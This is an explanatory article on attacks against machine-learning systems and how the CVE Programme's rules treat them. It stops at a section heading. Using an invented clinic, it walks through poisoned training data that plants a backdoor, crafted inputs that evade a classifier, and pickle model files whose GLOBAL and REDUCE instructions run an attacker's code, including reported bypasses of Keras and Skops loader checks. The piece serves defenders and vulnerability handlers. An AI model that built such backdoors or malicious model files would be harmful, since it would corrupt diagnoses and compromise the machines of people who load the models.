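# How attacks on AI models differ from ordinary software flaws, and which of them receive CVE identifiers

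## The parts of an AI system and the ways each can be attacked

An AI model is a large set of numbers. A computer adjusts them by working through examples until calculations with them give useful answers, such as a diagnosis from an X-ray or the next word of a sentence. Ordinary software loads the model and gives it inputs, and ordinary hardware stores the numbers and does the arithmetic. An attacker can corrupt the answers through the software, the hardware, the inputs or the examples. Tampering with the examples has no close counterpart in conventional programs, whose behaviour comes from code that somebody wrote.

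Security teams track flaws in conventional products with CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers. Each is a public number for one disclosed vulnerability in one or more named products. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) puts the total at 1,500 in 1999, the scheme's first year, and at about 140,000 by August 2020. Much routine security work depends on these identifiers. Scanning tools work out which version of a program a machine is running and look up the CVE identifiers for that version. Spring and colleagues read the rules for US federal civilian agencies as requiring patches only for flaws that have one. The scheme handles ordinary coding errors in machine-learning libraries well, such as CVE-2018-10055, a memory error in Google's TensorFlow, but it is harder to apply to flaws in what a model has learned.

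### What a trained model consists of

Training sets the model's numbers, which engineers call weights. To train a classifier, developers usually start with labelled examples, such as X-rays that doctors have marked "pneumonia" or "healthy". The training program computes an answer for each image, measures how far it is from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, and the developers then test the model on images they held back. Inference is the use of the finished model to label new images, with the weights left unchanged. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise divides attacks on machine learning into those at the training stage and those at the deployment stage.

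A model's weights can't be used without a description of the calculation they belong to. On Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, a small file named config.json holds this description, including details such as the number of layers, and a separate, much larger file holds the weights (*Hub documentation*). *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that loading software first reads the description and rebuilds the empty structure, then fills in the weights.

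Language models need two further parts. A tokeniser cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number, since the model can calculate only with numbers. A prompt template combines the operator's instructions, the user's message and any earlier turns into a single text in the format the model requires. The template is a small program. In the GGUF file format, it is a script written in the Jinja2 templating language and stored among the model file's settings, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF*. An X-ray classifier needs neither part, but it has settings for scaling an image and evening out its brightness.

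Someone who checks only a model's weights can miss an attack. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives two examples. A tampered tokeniser can split dangerous strings of text differently. A malicious adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that users add to customise a model, can change the model's behaviour without altering the original weights.

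All these parts have to get from the developer's computer to the user's. Serialisation writes the model's objects from a program's memory to a file, and deserialisation rebuilds them from that file. Some formats store little besides numbers and names. Others, of which Python's pickle is the best known, store instructions for rebuilding the objects, and a program that follows those instructions may run an attacker's code. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models on Hugging Face, notes that developers designed the safetensors format to avoid that risk. Model files also vary in what else they contain. The open-source project GGML designed the GGUF format to hold everything needed to load a model, so one download may include the structure, settings and template as well as the weights.

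### The software and hardware around it

A library loads the model and needs code for that model's particular calculation. If the library lacks this code, the model's author can supply it in Python files. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026) describes this process in Hugging Face's transformers library. The settings file names the author's Python classes, and when the user loads the model with `trust_remote_code` set to true, the library downloads the code and runs it. If the code is malicious, the library is still doing only what the user requested by choosing that setting.

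Once the model is loaded, an inference server accepts requests and returns answers, which an application, such as a clinic's image viewer, shows to a person. Both programs can have ordinary bugs.

The hardware matters because it holds a working copy of the model's weights. Loading the model copies them from a file on disk into memory, usually that of a graphics processor, which does most of the arithmetic. The copy may stay there for weeks while the server answers requests. It can change during that time, and inspecting the file on disk would not reveal the change.

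### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit, attack, incident

A weakness is a general type of error. MITRE's *About CWE* describes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses. One entry, CWE-787, is the out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it.

A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a particular product that an attacker can exploit to violate that product's security. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) describe that violation as harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, integrity means that the system and its data remain accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can reach the system when they need it.

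CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of reported flaws.) NIST's glossary defines an *attack* as any malicious activity that attempts to disrupt, degrade or destroy a system or its information, or to collect what it holds. Its entry on *security incident* includes any occurrence that actually or potentially jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability, whether or not it is malicious, so an incident may involve no exploit and no attacker.

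CERT/CC also distinguishes vulnerabilities in a product, such as Windows 10, from vulnerabilities in an instance of it, such as one server running Windows 10. A CVE identifier refers to a flaw in the product, which may not affect a given instance, depending on its configuration. The maker fixes the product, and the people who run the instances then have to install the fix.

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation, often the product's maker, that the CVE Program has authorised to assign identifiers within a stated scope. FIRST, an international forum of response teams, publishes the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10.

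### Four compromises at one clinic

Suppose a small clinic uses free X-ray classifiers downloaded from a public site. Each one labels a chest image "pneumonia" or "healthy". Over a year, the clinic suffers four separate compromises.

A clinic installs an X-ray classifier whose model file contains code that runs as soon as the clinic's software loads the file. The clinic cleans up and installs a different classifier, unaware that somebody slipped altered images into its training data. This model has learned a backdoor that makes it report "healthy" for any X-ray with a small white square in the corner, though it otherwise works normally. The clinic replaces it with a third model, trained without tampering. A man who needs a clean result for a visa then submits a digital X-ray with faint changes, invisible to a radiologist, that make the model give the wrong answer. Finally, a fault in the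 server's memory changes one of the model's weights.

These cases can be classified by how the attacker got in, which part they altered, which security property was lost, and who can make the repair.

| Compromise | Route | Part altered | Property lost | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File that runs code | The downloaded model file | The clinic's computer, and anything on it | Any or all of the three | The library's maintainers, if the library is at fault; otherwise the clinic |
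| Tampered training images | The training data, before release | The weights, as learned | Integrity | The model's developer, by retraining |
| Crafted X-ray | The input | Only the input | Integrity | Nobody completely |
| Memory fault | The server's hardware | One weight, in working memory | Integrity | The clinic, by reloading; the hardware maker, for good |

These routes require different levels of access. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the research literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. Someone has to plant the altered images, and someone has to put the white square on an X-ray. The visa applicant only has to submit a picture, and because the model is public, he can download a copy and calculate which changes will work. The memory fault may not involve an attacker. A failing chip or stray radiation can change a stored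 bit, and so can a hostile program on the same machine under some conditions. The damage is an incident in each case, but it is an attack only if a hostile program caused it.

The crafted X-ray changes none of the clinic's files or model weights, which makes it hard to identify a faulty part. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, points out that such evasion attacks may affect any model that takes inputs, across very different kinds of algorithm. It is therefore hard to list vulnerable and safe versions, as a security notice for a conventional program would.

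Malicious code on the clinic's computer can copy patient records, alter diagnoses or lock the staff out. The other three attacks mainly damage integrity, though Bieringer and colleagues also count poisoning as an attack on availability when it makes a model too poor to use. How much a wrong output matters depends on the setting. In their example, a vision system that confuses red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but a nuisance at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples.

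Knowing which security property an attack compromised is not enough to choose a remedy. An attacker can steal a model by copying its file, or by sending it thousands of queries and training an imitation on the answers. Both breach confidentiality, and Bieringer and colleagues observe that practitioners tend not to distinguish between them. But better file permissions would stop the copying, not the queries.

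The four cases differ most in how they can be repaired. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm but leaves the flaw in place. If a loading library ran the code in the clinic's file even though its maintainers had promised it would not, they can issue a fix that every user can install. If the format runs code by design, the clinic can only delete the file and rebuild the machine. The backdoored model needs retraining without the altered images, if its developer can find them. One mitigation for crafted X-rays is for developers to generate such images themselves and add them to the training data with correct labels, but NIST warns that this lowers accuracy, and stronger attacks have repeatedly broken earlier defences in this field.

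### One wrong diagnosis, several causes

A much simplified classifier shows how all four compromises can end in the same false "healthy". Let *a* be the cloudiness of the lung, from 0 to 1, and *c* the brightness of the image's corner, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model computes

score = 5*a* + *wc* − 3

where the weight *w* is 0 in an honest model, and the software reports "pneumonia" when the score is above 0. A sick patient has *a* = 0.8 and an X-ray with a black corner. The score is 5 × 0.8 − 3 = 1, and the report is correct. Now take the compromises one at a time:

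- Code in the model file raises the reporting threshold from 0 to 5. The score is still 1, and the software reports "healthy".
- Tampered training images have taught the model *w* = −6. With a black corner the score stays at 1, so ordinary tests find nothing wrong. With a white square in the corner it falls to 1 − 6 = −5.
- Faint changes to the image lower the measured cloudiness to 0.55, and the score becomes −0.25.
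- A memory fault flips the bit that stores the sign of the weight 5. The score becomes −5 × 0.8 − 3 = −7.

A real image model has millions of weights and uses thousands of pixels, so an attacker can alter an X-ray by changing many pixels, each too slightly for a person to notice.

The clinic's staff see only the word "healthy" on a screen, but some checks can narrow down the cause. If the weights in memory differ from those on disk, a memory fault is likely, although malicious code with control of the computer could make the same change. A checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, would reveal that someone had swapped the file after its release, but not that it had a backdoor, because the publisher computed the checksum from weights that already contained it. Running the same X-ray through the same model on a clean machine helps more. The answer will be correct if the problem was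 in the clinic's software or memory, but a backdoored model or a crafted image will still produce the wrong one.

Those last two are harder to tell apart, and either can look like the ordinary mistakes that every classifier makes. Bieringer and colleagues say it may be impossible to prove exactly what caused a model's bad behaviour. Even finding a malicious image in the training data does not show that the model learned anything from it.

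## What the CVE rules count as a vulnerability

Someone who finds the cause of a false "healthy" result can report the problem, and a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) then decides whether it gets a CVE identifier. CNAs follow the CVE Program's Operational Rules. Version 4.2.0 of the rules took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules mention artificial intelligence only once, in a clause that bars CNAs from rejecting a flaw because of the technology involved. The same clauses apply to AI products as to routers and web browsers.

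### The definition and the force of each clause

The two halves of the definition are an exploitable weakness in a product and a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A maker sets an explicit policy when it states in a manual that only administrators can read a log. An implicit policy is an unwritten expectation, for example that a web shop's customers can't see each other's addresses.

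Neither half of the definition mentions faulty code. An insecure default setting can be a vulnerability, and the word "behaviours" might cover something a model has learned, which is part of the dispute over whether a model can have a CVE identifier. But someone still has to name the policy that the behaviour violates, which is hard to do for many of a model's wrong answers.

In the CVE rules, MUST makes an action mandatory, SHOULD recommends it, and MAY leaves it to the CNA. The CVE Board can remove a CNA's status after serious or repeated violations of MUST clauses. Most of the clauses on what counts as a vulnerability use SHOULD, so two careful CNAs can reach opposite conclusions about the same flaw without breaking the rules.

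Twelve clauses matter most for AI. Some have new numbers in version 4.2.0, so older articles and advisories may cite them differently.

| Subject | Clause in 4.2.0 | Clause in 4.0 and 4.1 | Force | Text in 4.2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's judgement | 4.1.1 | 4.1.1 | SHOULD | Same |
| Security impact | 4.1.2 | 4.1.2 | SHOULD NOT | Same |
| Insecure defaults | 4.1.3 | 4.1.3, 4.1.4 | SHOULD, with a MAY | Much longer |
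| Physical attacks | 4.1.4 | 4.1.5 | SHOULD NOT | Same |
| Bypass of imperfect detection | 4.1.6 | 4.1.7 | SHOULD NOT | New wording |
| Malicious code | 4.1.7 | 4.1.8 | MUST NOT | Same |
| Products modified to become malicious | 4.1.8 | 4.1.9 | MAY | Same |
| Independent fixability | 4.1.9 | 4.1.10 | SHOULD | Same |
| Type of technology | 4.2.3 | 4.2.3 | MUST NOT | Same |
| Products never publicly available | 4.2.10 | 4.2.10 | SHOULD NOT | Same |
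| Specifications | 4.2.14 | 4.2.14 | MUST | Same |
| Assignment when in doubt | 4.4.3 | 4.4.3 | SHOULD | Same |

Ten of the twelve have therefore kept their wording since version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules, which took effect in August 2024. Version 4.1 from May 2025 mainly added guidance on products that their makers no longer support. Changes don't apply retroactively, so an identifier that a CNA assigned in 2025 is still governed by the rules in force at the time.

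### One report, from finder to scanner

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in PixView, an invented image viewer. Opening a picture file with a false width makes PixView write past the end of its memory, which an attacker could use to run code. The programme's public list of partners includes each CNA's scope, and the researcher finds there that PixView's maker is a CNA for its own products. The maker therefore gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier, called the right of first refusal. Since August 2026, a CNA loses this right unless it offers a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict assignment or publication. A reporting form that required every finder to stay silent would presumably not meet this condition.

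The maker confirms the flaw and reserves an identifier, such as CVE-1900-0001 (the programme sets aside the prefix CVE-1900 for examples). It then releases a fix in PixView 3.2 and publishes an advisory. Once the identifier is public, the maker should publish the CVE record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record must name at least one affected product, state the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in English and link to a public source. The PixView record would list versions before 3.2 and the weakness CWE-787, an out-of-bounds write. Under version 4.2.0 of the CVE rules, a CNA may temporarily leave out the type if it is still unknown.

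CNAs should assign identifiers "whether or not a Fix is available", so the lack of a patch for a backdoored model does not by itself rule out an identifier.

The record next reaches NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), usually in less than an hour, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. NIST's analysts may then "enrich" the record by checking the public references, choosing a weakness type, adding a CVSS score if there is none, and listing the affected products in Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard, machine-readable scheme for naming products. A scanner at an architect's office compares those names with the programs on the office's computers and flags PixView 3.1, so the office installs version 3.2.

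If the maker refuses, the next step depends on whether the flaw is public. If it is private and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the dispute procedure. If the maker agrees that it is a vulnerability but won't assign an identifier, version 4.2.0 of the rules doesn't require a dispute. A requester that is itself a CNA with the right scope may then assign one or ask a CNA of last resort to do so. MITRE runs one, and both makers and finders can use its CVE Program request form.

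The maker has 72 hours to respond to a public flaw. If it refuses or stays silent, a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

Anyone may dispute a decision or the content of a record, though CNAs should first try to settle the matter with those involved. If a CNA tags a published record as "disputed", the record stays public and includes an explanation. A CNA can also reject its own published record, for instance after concluding that no vulnerability existed. An identifier therefore shows that some CNA judged a flaw to be a vulnerability, and that judgement can change.

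### The maker's word and the harm done

If a maker determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree (4.1.1). For example, if a firm announces that its electronic door locks broadcast their serial numbers to any nearby phone and calls this a vulnerability, a CNA that thinks the leak is trivial should still accept the firm's decision. The rules have no matching clause for a maker that denies a vulnerability. If the firm calls the leak harmless, the finder can dispute that, and once the leak is public and the firm has refused an identifier, a Root has to decide for itself whether the leak is a vulnerability. An AI developer's declaration that its model is vulnerable therefore comes close to settling the question, but its denial does not.

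A problem with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability (4.1.2). The rules' examples of impact are greater access for an attacker, reduced availability of the target, and any other violation of security policy. A page-numbering error in a word processor is just a bug, because nobody gains anything from it. A mail server that crashes on one malformed message has a vulnerability, because anyone can send that message and cut off the server's users. Classifiers make mistakes without any attacker, so a report about a wrong answer needs to explain what somebody gains by causing it.

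### Default settings

Under version 4.1 of the CVE rules, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not an authorised user's well-documented changes to settings. For example, a router has a vulnerability if it leaves the factory with its administration page open to the internet and the password "admin", but not if its owner read the warning and then opened the page.

Version 4.2.0 keeps both principles and adds guidance on the cases between them. CNAs should count a default setting as a vulnerability if its effect on security is surprising or poorly documented, or if it enables direct exploitation. They may decline to count defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. If a maker changes a default to fix a security weakness, other CNAs should accept that the old setting was a vulnerability.

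These clauses can conflict. Suppose a database accepts connections without a password until its owner sets one, and the first page of the manual warns about this. A CNA should count that default as a vulnerability because an attacker can exploit it directly, but may decline to because every administrator knows about it. According to the rules, such decisions probably need judgement and may be disputed more than others. For AI, the decision is easy for a setting like `trust_remote_code`, which the user has to turn on, but hard for libraries that run code from a model file by default and warn about it in their documentation.

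### Physical attacks and imperfect defences

Under the CVE rules, physical attacks should count as evidence of a vulnerability only when the product has a specific feature, claim or policy that defends against them (4.1.4). For example, a thief who unscrews a laptop and copies its disk has not exploited a vulnerability. But if the laptop's maker promises that it starts only with approved components, and the thief gets round that check, his attack is evidence of one. The same rule applies to physical access to a processor or memory. Whether a changed weight in a server's memory counts therefore depends partly on whether the attacker needed to touch the machine, and on what the hardware's maker had promised.

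Under the clause on imperfect detection (4.1.6), a defence that is expected to fail sometimes does not have a vulnerability just because it fails. For example, no virus scanner recognises every virus, so rewriting a virus until a scanner passes it does not reveal a vulnerability in the scanner. A specific flaw in the implementation can count, such as a scanner skipping every file whose name is longer than 200 characters. So can a technique that is fundamentally ineffective. Version 4.2.0 extends the clause to exploit mitigations, such as loading a program at a random place in memory so that an attacker has to guess where its parts are.

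The new wording also drops an example from versions 4.0 and 4.1, under which a bypass could count if the product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". A CNA can still count such a bypass under the definition, because a broken claim may violate an explicit security policy. Filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and tools that search model files for malicious code are both imperfect detectors. Someone who bypasses one now has a weaker case for an identifier if their only argument is that the maker overstated what the product detects.

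### Malicious code and tampered products

General-purpose malicious code must not count as a vulnerability (4.1.7). The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 has no CVE identifier, but the Windows flaw it used to spread has one, CVE-2017-0144. Ransomware does what its author intended, and its victims need to remove it rather than install a corrected version.

A legitimate product that someone has modified to be malicious may count as a vulnerability (4.1.8). In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in two releases of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux distributions, and Red Hat assigned it CVE-2024-3094. The identifier was useful in the usual way, because administrators could search for the two releases and replace them.

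A model file that an attacker wrote and uploaded under a new name looks more like ransomware, while a respected model that somebody tampered with before release looks more like XZ Utils. The second clause is only a MAY, so the rules allow a CNA to decline to assign an identifier for a tampered model.

### Counting the flaws

CNAs should treat flaws as separate vulnerabilities if each can be fixed independently (4.1.9). For example, a web shop might let visitors read other people's orders through its search page and change prices through its basket. Its programmers can fix either flaw without fixing the other, so these are two vulnerabilities and should get two identifiers. If one error does harm only by causing another, as when a miscalculated size makes a program write past the end of its memory, the two count as one vulnerability. A CNA that can't tell whether flaws are independent should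 assign a single identifier.

The CVE Board wants to make this rule stricter. At its meeting on 2 September 2026, it discussed records that bundle several vulnerabilities under one identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) list a plan to change the relevant SHOULDs to MUSTs after a one-week vote, and to draw up penalties for CNAs that don't comply, up to removal from the programme. The reasoning is that scanners and response teams work better with one flaw per identifier. Whether or not it is mandatory, the test is hard to apply to learned behaviour, because retraining a model to remove one fault can change its other behaviour too.

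The same flaw can also affect several products. If five photo programs contain the same faulty code, they share one identifier, and the CNA must not assign more. A different clause (4.2.14) applies when products follow a common specification or use another product's functions. The number of identifiers then depends on whether there is a secure way to use the specification or functions.

A zip archive can contain a file name such as `../../settings`, which can make a program that doesn't check names write outside the folder the user chose. Programs can use the zip format securely by refusing such names, so each program known to make the mistake must get its own identifier. But if a wireless standard required every device to use a cipher that attackers can break, no maker could follow the standard safely, and the flaw would have to get a single identifier covering all affected devices. If the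 CNA is unsure whether a secure way exists, it should assign separate identifiers.

Model formats that can run code during loading raise the same issue. Under the clause, a library should receive an identifier if it could have read the format safely but didn't. If there is no safe way to read the format, there should be at most one identifier, and a CNA must first decide whether documented behaviour of that kind is a vulnerability.

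### Which products qualify, and what happens in doubt

Clause 4.2.3, the only one that mentions artificial intelligence and machine learning, forbids CNAs to base a decision solely on the type of technology. It also mentions cloud services. If a webmail provider has a flaw that shows users each other's messages, a CNA can't dismiss the report merely because the software runs on the provider's own servers. If the CNA assigned an identifier, the record would carry a tag showing that the product exists only as a hosted service. The CNA could still decline on other grounds. Its duty to assign is clearest when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when people other than the maker need to act or assess their risk, and users may have nothing to do if the provider has already repaired its servers.

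Under this clause, refusing to assign an identifier just because a product uses AI breaks the rules. A refusal may still be justified if the model's error has no security impact, since the rest of the rules determine whether a flaw qualifies.

Products that were never publicly available should not get identifiers (4.2.10). Nobody outside a company can install a payroll program it wrote for its own staff, so a public identifier for the program's flaws would help no one. The same would hold for a classifier that a clinic trained for itself and never released. The rule does not exclude a free model on a public site.

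If a CNA still can't decide whether an issue is a vulnerability after a reasonable effort in good faith, it should err on the side of assigning an identifier (4.4.3), so that people can at least refer to the "Vulnerability-like" issue by a common name. For example, if a neighbour's remote control sometimes triggers a garage-door opener, engineers might disagree for months over whether the cause is radio interference or a missing security check. An identifier would let owners and shops discuss the issue in the meantime.

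That clause favours AI cases more than any other clause does, but it applies only when a CNA is in doubt, so it doesn't affect one that has firmly concluded that models can't have vulnerabilities. The rules also let CNAs recognise new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change, as they did with CVE-2004-2761, which concerns a cryptographic algorithm that growing computing power made insecure. If a consensus forms around a vulnerability-like issue, the programme must consider whether to update its rules.

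### The National Vulnerability Database in 2026

An identifier helps most when scanners can match it to installed software. Until April 2026, NIST aimed to enrich every record in the NVD with the data needed for this matching. NIST (2026) explains that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up.

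Since 15 April 2026 NIST has given priority to three groups of records: flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, of flaws that attackers have already used; flaws in software that the federal government uses; and flaws in "critical software" under Executive Order 14028. All other records still appear in the database, labelled "Lowest Priority". NIST also moved its backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score where a CNA has supplied one.

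The list of critical software reproduced in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) includes operating systems, web browsers and backup tools, but has no category for AI libraries. A library qualifies only if it is part of listed software that needs it to work. A library for loading models would usually have to qualify through federal use or a known attack instead. A popular one may well do so, but a small one that a few hundred hospitals depend on probably won't.

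Suppose such a small library has a flaw that lets a model file run code. The CNA publishes a complete record, with the affected versions and a high severity score. The NVD lists it within the hour but may never add the CPE names. A scanner that matches products by those names can then miss the library, while one that reads the CNA's version data can still find it. The hospital's protection depends much more than before on how well the CNA filled in the record. That CNA is often the library's maker, and its severity score is now the only one most users will see.

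NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss high-impact flaws. Anyone can email to request enrichment, which NIST will schedule "as resources allow", but this helps only users who already know that the flaw exists. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August the institute asked the public how to modernise the database now that researchers use AI to find vulnerabilities.

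## How loading a model file can run an attacker's code

The clinic's first compromise came from a classifier whose file ran code as soon as the clinic's software loaded it. Some model formats allow this because the file specifies which functions will rebuild the model's objects, and whoever writes the file chooses those functions. Other formats hold only data, so an attacker needs a bug in the program that reads the file to run code. An image file similarly holds little besides colours and sizes, so opening a photograph normally can't run code.

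### Pickle files are small programs

The machine-learning library PyTorch saves models with Python's pickle by default. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes the usual file as a zip archive. Inside the archive, the weights are in separate files of raw numbers, and a pickle file named `data.pkl` contains the instructions for assembling the saved objects around the weights.

Python carries out those instructions on a simple stack machine. The stack is a pile of values, and each instruction adds values to the top or takes some off. Most instructions only create numbers, text or lists. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, single out the ones that attackers need. GLOBAL gives the name of a function or class, which the machine imports and places on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result in their place. The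 file traced here does nothing except print the word "hello":

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top at the right |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `builtins print` | Finds Python's `print` function | `print` |
| MARK | Marks where the arguments begin | `print`, mark |
| UNICODE `hello` | Adds a piece of text | `print`, mark, "hello" |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the mark into one group | `print`, ("hello") |
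| REDUCE | Calls `print` with that group, so "hello" appears on the screen | None |
| STOP | Hands the top value to the program that loaded the file | Empty |

According to the documentation of Python's *pickle* module, pickle stores a function's name and the name of its module, not the function's code, and the loader uses those names to look up the function. An attacker can therefore name any function installed on the victim's computer, including functions that come with Python for deleting files and running operating-system commands.

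A program that loaded this file would soon run into a problem, because it would receive None, Python's empty value, instead of a model. An attacker can avoid that by adding the instructions for a real model after the call, since the machine returns only the value on top of the stack at the end. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) demonstrated this in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They inserted a call that listed the files in the current folder before the model's own instructions.

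Legitimate models need function calls too. A developer can choose a function to rebuild each kind of object, and pickle writes that function's name into the file. Pickle's documentation warns readers to "only unpickle data you trust", so a library that runs a malicious pickle file is working as described. Other languages have similar mechanisms. *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza*, from the software security company JFrog, gives the example of H2O, a machine-learning platform that rebuilt part of each imported model with Java's own object loader, which a malicious model could use to run code.

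Safer formats have existed for years, but pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Users downloaded repositories that offered only pickle models more than 400 million times a month.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's `weights_only` option keeps the pickle format but uses a more restricted loader. Ordinary pickle imports any function that the file names. The restricted loader looks up each name in a fixed dictionary and stops if the name is missing. According to comments in the loader's source code, the dictionary contains tensor types, functions for rebuilding tensors (the tables of numbers that hold a model's weights), and a few standard Python containers. The file that prints "hello" would fail at its first instruction because `print` is not in the dictionary.

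The `weights_only` option has been on by default since PyTorch 2.6, but PyTorch's developers warn that it only reduces the opportunities for attack. A file can still make the program hang or run out of memory. The developers try to prevent memory corruption during loading but don't rule it out, and a malformed tensor can cause it later, when other code uses the tensor. JFrog built a model that loaded under `weights_only` and then overwrote files when someone used it.

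The restriction also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models, and 219 of them (15.4%) had a model that needed something outside the dictionary. PyTorch's error message advises users to add the missing names to the dictionary or turn the restriction off, but only if they trust the source. Some libraries turn the restriction off for the user. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this in its own loading function because its models use classes that PyTorch doesn't allow.

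A longer list of permitted functions would help if someone could work out which functions each library's models require. PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses each library's source code to make a list for that library. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of the 252 benign ones.

### Formats that describe the model as data

Developers can also avoid pickle altogether. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five popular libraries (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) save models. It examines whether each file contains everything needed to rebuild the model or only part of it, such as the weights, and whether it saves program objects directly, as pickle does, or describes them in a data format such as JSON, a common text format for structured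 data.

Storing a model in a data format such as JSON doesn't by itself make it safe to load. Keras and XGBoost both use JSON. Every XGBoost model has the same basic structure, which is built into the library, so the file doesn't have to name any code. A Keras model can combine many kinds of layer, including ones its developer invented, so its file has to name the code for each. A loader has to check more when the format can describe more kinds of model.

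| Format | What the file may express | What a safe loader would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Calls to any Python function on the computer | Every function and what it will do |
| Pickle with `weights_only` | Calls to a short list of functions | That each name is on the list |
| Keras | Layers, named by module and class, and Lambda layers that contain code | That each name belongs to a permitted class, and that no Lambda code runs without the user's consent |
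| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of TensorFlow operations, some of which use files or the network | Which operations appear, and with which file paths and addresses |
| Skops | A tree of Python types, functions and methods | That the user approved every untrusted name, and that the loader uses exactly those names |
| ONNX | A graph of operators from a limited set, which extra libraries can extend | That the operators are known and the sizes make sense |
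| safetensors | Named tensors | That the stated sizes and positions match the data |

A **Keras** file is a zip archive whose main part, `config.json`, lists the model's layers. An entry might specify the class `Dense` from the module `keras.layers`, with 64 outputs. The loader finds that class and creates the layer. The JSON contains no code, but it supplies a name and arguments, as GLOBAL and REDUCE do in a pickle file. If the loader accepted any name, a file could make it call any function.

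Keras also has Lambda layers, which let a developer use a small Python function as a layer, for example one that halves every number. Saving such a layer can put the function's compiled code into the file. The `safe_mode` option, which is on by default, is meant to make Keras reject that code, but Digregorio and colleagues got past Keras's checks in several ways. Keras's developers have since tightened those checks. Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

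Tighter checks protect only the people who install them. Keras 3.9.0, released in March 2025, contained an important fix for the loader. It was the most popular version over the next three weeks, but users also downloaded version 2.15.0, from 2023, about 1.1 million times in that time.

**Skops** is a format that Hugging Face introduced for scikit-learn models. Its loader lists the types it doesn't already trust and refuses the file until the user approves them. This relies on the user knowing whether an unfamiliar name is dangerous, and on the loader using the names it displayed. Digregorio and colleagues found two flaws that let a file show the user one name and run something else.

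**TensorFlow's SavedModel** stores the model as a graph of operations, such as multiplying two tensors and adding a third. A graph can use only the operations that TensorFlow provides, but some can read or write files or send data over a network. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) ran four attacks that other researchers had built from such operations. One sent a private login key to an outside server, and another added the attacker's key to the list of keys the computer accepts. The attacks took effect during inference, so monitoring only the file's loading would have missed them.

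A scanner can't reject every SavedModel file that contains these operations, because benign models can contain them too. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) tested scanners on the same four attacks. Two scanners warned about some or all of the attacks, but gave identical warnings for benign models with the same operations. TensorFlow's developers describe the format as insecure for models from untrusted sources.

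**ONNX** also stores a graph, but allows only a limited set of mathematical operators, and converting a model to ONNX discards the original Python objects. But many scikit-learn models can't be converted, and the format suits inference much better than further training.

Researchers disagree about how safe ONNX is. Digregorio and colleagues consider code execution through it unlikely, while Casey and colleagues class it as unsafe because they could put an operating-system command into a file's descriptive notes. Digregorio's view fits the mechanism better, because loading the file doesn't run the command. The victim also has to run a script that extracts the text and executes it. By Casey's standard, almost any format with a comment field would be unsafe.

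**safetensors** holds only the weights. Kellas and colleagues report that it has been through independent security audits. The code for the model's structure must come from elsewhere, sometimes from the model's author through `trust_remote_code`. A safetensors file does not protect a user who also runs a malicious script from the same repository. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face models, or 1.74%.

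### Bugs in the programs that read data formats

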